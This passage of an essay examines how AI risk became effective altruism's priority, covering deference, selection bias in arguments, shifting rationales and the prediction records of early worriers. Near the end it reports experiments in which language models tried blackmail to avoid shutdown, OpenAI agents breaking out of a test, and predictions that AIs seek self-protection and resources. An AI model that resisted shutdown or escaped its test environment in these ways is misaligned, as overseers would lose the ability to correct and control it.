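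Effective altruism has no leader, but it does have a central organisation. By Gleiberman's account, in 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran the EA Forum, chose who could attend the main conferences, supported student groups, wrote their course material and coached members before interviews. Robinson says that the Centre supports the movement without directing it. Even so, these roles give it a strong influence on what newcomers hear.

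Robinson's point about money is a good answer to anyone who thinks the work on poverty was only ever a front, because it would have been a very expensive one. It answers the complaint about recruitment less well, because the much smaller sums that pay for student groups and conferences have gone mostly to organisations that favour long-term causes.

Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, offered a different defence. When AI became a major cause, he was sceptical and found it "a little bit off-putting", which is the reaction Gleiberman's critics of "bait and switch" describe. But he stayed, and he now thinks he was "totally wrong about it" and that nobody would take the danger very seriously today without the people who started early.

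## Does the way the priority formed tell us whether it is right?

AI could be dangerous even if the harshest critics' histories were accurate in every detail, and a few people who dreamed of remaking humanity had slipped AI risk into a movement that wanted to fight malaria. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. For example, the chemist August Kekulé was right that benzene is a ring, though he said the idea came to him while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail.

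The origins of the priority matter to anyone who relies on other people's agreement, as most people must on a subject this difficult. Agreement is evidence for a claim only if people would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that AI risk deserves to be the top priority, then learns that a group of careful people ranks it first. If such a group would rank it first 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the outsider's estimate should rise to 25%. If the group's recruiters and funders would have led it to the same conclusion whether or not the claim was true, the estimate should stay at 10%. The history of the priority helps to show which case is closer to the truth, but it doesn't affect how good the arguments are.

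### A one-sided search for arguments

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) complained that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI was dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. The arguments people hear are therefore a biased sample.

For example, suppose there are 20 equally strong arguments on each side. People who work on the subject full time find 16 of the arguments for concern, while critics who write an occasional article find 4 of the arguments against. A fair-minded listener will think the case for concern is four times as strong, although the two sides are equal. The listener could correct for this by dividing each count by the share of arguments that people had found, since 16 ÷ 0.8 and 4 ÷ 0.2 both equal 20, but in real life nobody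 knows those shares.

Listeners also select themselves. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes Philip Trammell's description of how this happens. People hear a first round of arguments, and only those who find it convincing stay for the next. If 1,000 people start and a fifth of the remaining listeners leave after each of five rounds, 410 hear the last round and 328 of them accept it. The believers can then truthfully say that four in five people who heard the whole case agree with it, and that every sceptic gave up at a step most listeners accepted. Yet about two-thirds of the original thousand were not persuaded, and the same could happen with a false claim.

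Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics. People who find the proofs of God's existence unconvincing rarely spend a career refuting them, so the proofs' defenders usually know the debate better than the critics do. But one member pointed out that defenders of evolution also felt they won every argument against creationists, and they were right about evolution.

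People would also see a lopsided collection of arguments if the danger were real. One reader told Sempere that critics had probably made plenty of effort, but only the shallow kind people make to win a casual argument. This reader also thought the field was old enough that it was unlikely everyone had missed a major consideration, so people could judge the arguments for themselves. Another reader, replying to Noosphere89, had held back for years for fear of being fooled by clever people. Reading the critics and finding that they missed the main points gradually changed this reader's mind.

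That is some evidence, but Trammell's filter would also produce weak critics, because the people who could have made the best case against AI risk would have left to do something else. The Forecasting Research Institute's long study came closest to keeping such people involved, and it barely changed its sceptics' minds. But the institute had chosen people who disagreed, so the result does not show how randomly chosen people would respond. Philosophers have since given the sceptical arguments more attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyses them in detail, although Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on AI risk.

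Sempere mainly objected to the confidence of people who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 80% or more. His own estimate was about 10%. He still thought the risk was important, and he didn't think the gap between the two estimates mattered very much in practice, though it made him keener on precautions, such as bunkers, that would also help against other disasters. Most people would want somebody working on a 10% chance of catastrophe. The selection argument would undermine the priority itself only if it lowered the estimate much further, to something like the superforecasters' 0.38%.

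### How many independent judgments?

Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, tend to become more worried. They might be learning from experts, or they might be adopting their new friends' opinions. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people and came away thinking that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are right. (An instructor told him that the camp had since tried to fix this.)

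If many people agree because someone they respect agrees, counting them exaggerates the evidence. Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* people make errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about five. Adding another 900 people with the same correlation would still leave the total at about five. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk, but it does not have to be large for a crowd of believers to amount to a handful of independent judgments.

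In a small survey in October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most. According to *Deference on AI timelines*, the two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Christiano and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because all three had ties to Open Philanthropy and relied on similar assumptions. Anyone could take the survey, and people who like to think for themselves may have been more likely to answer. One reader said that even the opinions they considered their own owed a lot to Cotra and Kokotajlo.

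Deference can also distort the estimates people defer to. An employee of 80,000 Hours told Sempere how they had arrived at roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe this century. They found the arguments of more worried experts persuasive, settled on a lower figure than those experts gave, and then reduced it further to allow for the kinds of bias Sempere described. They noticed that if everyone discounts the experts' numbers, the experts have a reason to give more extreme ones.

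Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who was clever and had studied the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky had just published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best "die with dignity". The essay alarmed many readers, but Garfinkel thought it contained no substantial new argument, which suggests that they were alarmed because Yudkowsky believed its conclusion.

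Yudkowsky's defenders replied that inventing the arguments for AI risk was much harder than assigning them probabilities, and that anyone who explores new ground will make mistakes. One of them thought the movement's shift toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. But if many members moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, their agreement is not independent evidence that he deserved their trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel later added that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of it. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some may have been early because they were overconfident. Someone who first dismissed the idea and later accepted it, as Karnofsky did, has at least shown that they can change their mind.

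Deference is still sensible for newcomers, who can't check everything themselves, but it causes less trouble when people say they are deferring. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives examples, such as telling listeners that a date is simply Cotra's. One forecaster says in *Broad timelines* that they usually state probabilities close to their own view to avoid starting a chain of deference, but that after talking to so many people, they find it hard to separate their own view from other people's.

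This history suggests that only a few people reached their judgments independently. Wiener, Good and Posner each reached part of the argument without Yudkowsky. Tallinn got the argument from Yudkowsky and passed it on to Price, so their agreement counts as much less than three independent judgments. Karnofsky resisted for years, though he relied on a few friends for his information. Hinton and Bengio acted only when they saw what language models could do.

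### The reasons changed and the conclusion stayed

When people keep a conclusion after dropping the reasons they gave for it, we may suspect that those were never their real reasons. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) was struck by how differently people at a Future of Life Institute conference explained their concern about AI. He counted at least six serious arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

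*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) compared the newer arguments with those in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's case relied on AI improving in a sudden jump. Without a jump, it would be hard for a single machine to get decisively ahead of all the others. People could also learn from weaker machines, which would presumably make some clumsy attempts at deception before any machine succeeded.

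Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a jump in AI capabilities but kept the alignment problem. They argued that if badly aligned machines spread gradually through the economy, human values might slowly lose their influence, but left open whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Others worried about criminals and dictators misusing AI, wars between great powers, or competition so fierce that it destroys what people care about. Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were less detailed, and that the last three dangers would rarely threaten humanity's existence.

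Garfinkel, who had contributed many of Adamczewski's ideas, criticised the classic arguments at length in an interview for 80,000 Hours (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He still thought the movement might have been right to send more people to work on AI risk, even if it had overestimated the danger, because so few were working on it in 2017. But he thought people should be nervous about having made the right decision for partly wrong reasons.

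Not everyone remembers such a shift. One researcher replied to Garfinkel that the main views of 2020 were already visible in mid-2016, with MIRI's picture on one side and Christiano's on the other. By the summer of 2017, staff at leading organisations said something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. In this researcher's experience, few individuals had changed their minds, but younger people who mostly agreed with Christiano had joined and become prominent. If that is right, the average argument changed because new people joined, and nobody had to change their reasons.

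The two remembered even simple things differently. Garfinkel recalled people wondering whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, since general AI might arrive before they finished. The other researcher remembered only a joke about it. A third person had heard people raise the question seriously, and suggested that the Bay Area and Europe might have differed.

Ngo also suggested innocent explanations for part of the shift. The early writers may always have had several worries and emphasised one, or readers may have misunderstood them. He thought other explanations would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. New arguments for an old conclusion are also normal in a growing field, as long as people become less confident when an important old argument fails.

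By Garfinkel's account, many people did become less confident. Between about 2017 and 2020, the community grew less gloomy as it came to doubt that AI would advance in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky became more pessimistic. He recalls putting the chance of disaster at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was close to certain. People who share his pessimism argue that deep learning made the problem worse, because it produces systems whose inner workings nobody understands. That is a real reason for pessimism, but the original case rested on a different one.

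The argument that people were abandoning in 2019 has also become harder to dismiss. METR and the AI Futures Project now estimate that AI is considerably speeding up AI research. That is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than most critics of sudden jumps expected by 2026.

### What the early worriers got right and wrong

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to EA Global expecting to hear about bednets and found that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article worrying that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do a lot of good for poor people and animals. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

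Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers and banks would be preparing for a shock. Like Karnofsky, he later concluded that these institutions had not examined the question closely. He now takes the worriers' wilder predictions much more seriously. He also works for Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety for a decade, and this gives him reason to know the subject well but also to approve of the priority.

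His examples are mostly about the speed of progress. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and when Matthews wrote in April, investment was on track to reach $650–700 billion. Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions for 2025, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Kokotajlo attempted a harder forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when he published an essay describing what the world might look like in 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the essay with him and judged its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

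Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's predictions is very different. At about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 his institute thought it would probably build a superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a small team in a basement finding a few key insights and using little computing power to write a program that improves itself and soon overtakes the world. When Hanson pressed him, he suggested that the economy might then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

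Yudkowsky's defenders point out that the institute called its 2001 date "only a guess" and that he has disowned his earliest work. Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the failures and that a full list of predictions would look better. Matthews did roughly the opposite, choosing mainly people whose bets had turned out well. Nobody seems to have listed all the early worriers' predictions and scored them by the same standard.

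| Prediction | Made by | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction by default | Yudkowsky, 1999 | Wrong |
| A small institute builds superhuman AI, probably by 2010 | Singularity Institute, 2001 | Wrong |
| A few insights and little computing power are enough for an intelligence explosion | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Looks wrong: leading systems have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data |
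| Advanced AIs tend to protect themselves and acquire resources | Omohundro, 2008 | Partly borne out, but he gave no date or frequency |
| A machine with bad goals may behave well until people can't stop it | Bostrom, 2014 | Too vague to score so far |
| $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Too low |

The predictions about how AI systems would behave are the most relevant to safety and the hardest to score. A sceptic in 2008 would probably have found it far-fetched that language models would try blackmail to avoid a shutdown, or that OpenAI's agents would break out of a test, as they did in July 2026. But researchers designed the blackmail experiments to bring out bad behaviour, and an agent can break out of a test by pursuing its task recklessly, without seeking power or survival for itself. Wiener's warning about machines that pursue the wrong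 goal covers such a case at least as well as Omohundro's.

Many people worried about AI risk were too pessimistic about public concern. They feared that almost nobody would take the danger seriously in time, but by 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they did. Growing public attention had already led some of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study to lower their estimates of the risk. Public concern may still not lead to enough action, which was what worried Yudkowsky most.

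A few impressive successes are less surprising when many people make bold predictions. Luu examined the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022 and, according to *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, found both their results and their reasoning generally poor. Matthews also cites the extropians, some of the movement's intellectual ancestors, as a group whose speculations often went badly wrong. The people who worried about AI made better predictions about it than these groups' records would suggest, and several did so repeatedly and with numerical forecasts, which is hard to attribute to luck.

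### Being right about speed and being right about danger

Kurzweil also expected rapid progress in AI, and he looked forward to it. So did the heads of AI companies, whose forecasts Todd found more accurate than those of most experts. Rapid progress therefore favors the worriers' view over the view that powerful AI was a fantasy, but not over the view that it would arrive quickly and go well.

Capability progress does make catastrophe more likely, in a limited way. Suppose someone in 2015 gave powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The combined chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. If progress raises the chance of arrival to 90% and the 5% stays the same, the combined chance rises to 4.5%. That estimate is nine times as high, though nobody has learned anything new about whether AI will be hard to control. But someone who thought powerful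 AI had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe would still have little to fear.

The worriers' good record of predicting how fast AI would progress could also be a reason to trust their judgment on the second figure, and Matthews partly takes it that way. But the two questions call for different knowledge. People can predict investment and test scores from past trends, but there is no such trend for extinctions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was.

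Nobody will ever have a track record of predicting human extinction. If Yudkowsky is right and AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check the prediction. If humanity survives, that won't show whether an estimate of 10% was right, since a 10% danger usually does not happen. People can only test intermediate claims, such as whether AI systems hide what they are doing or whether training reliably gives them the goals their makers intended.

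Sempere agreed that an arbitrarily powerful machine would be very dangerous, but he also questioned how much that implied about the machines people would build in the next few decades. The danger might first appear in limited forms that people could learn from. The pessimists replied that weak systems with harmless flaws do not prevent anyone from building strong systems with dangerous ones, unless somebody uses the extra time to solve the problem.

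### Would people have worried anyway?

The commenter on Matthews's post who credited *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* with spreading the fear of AI had once thought AI would come to nothing. The commenter now accepted that the people worried about AI had been right about its progress, but doubted that they had made the world safer. Companies want reliable products, the commenter argued, so they would have studied what happens inside their models without the movement's encouragement. Australia's government had discussed an AI safety institute mainly in terms of deepfakes and jobs, which suggested that it might have acted anyway.

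Another member replied that effective altruists had helped staff government institutes and independent evaluators such as METR, often for less pay than they could have earned elsewhere. The member added that this work was worth having sooner, even if someone else would eventually have done it. A participant who took neither side objected that this missed the commenter's point that such staff and institutes might not reduce the danger, or might have existed anyway.

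Public concern about AI probably came from both capability progress and the movement's persuasion. Without the movement, ChatGPT and GPT-4 would very likely still have spread fear of AI after 2022, but that fear might have focused on jobs, fraud and weapons, with extinction as one worry among many. Hinton explains the danger with Omohundro's argument about power-seeking, which the movement had kept discussing for 15 years, and somebody had to write the 2023 statement on extinction and collect the signatures.

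The answer also affects how much mainstream concern counts as evidence. If the Pope and the United Nations would have issued their warnings without the movement, their agreement partly confirms its judgment. If the movement persuaded them, they are more like extra members of the crowd in the formula above. So effective altruists cannot take full credit for making the concern mainstream and also cite mainstream concern as independent support.

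In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj, a member of the movement since about 2013, raises the possibility that its main effect was to bring the danger closer. People worried about AI helped to fund and found AI companies, and they also developed some of the technology. Christiano and Amodei helped to invent a method of training models on human feedback. They intended it for alignment, but it also turned language models into useful assistants. People close to the movement also worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. When OpenAI was about to receive 10,000 new chips from Microsoft, Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model, though many colleagues doubted that it would work.

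henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. If it would not have, the movement may have done great harm by acting on its fears, but that would be no reason to think the fears were mistaken. Garfinkel made the same distinction in Yudkowsky's favour. He thought that Yudkowsky had probably done a lot of good by drawing attention to AI risk, and that this gave people almost no extra reason to accept his estimate of it.
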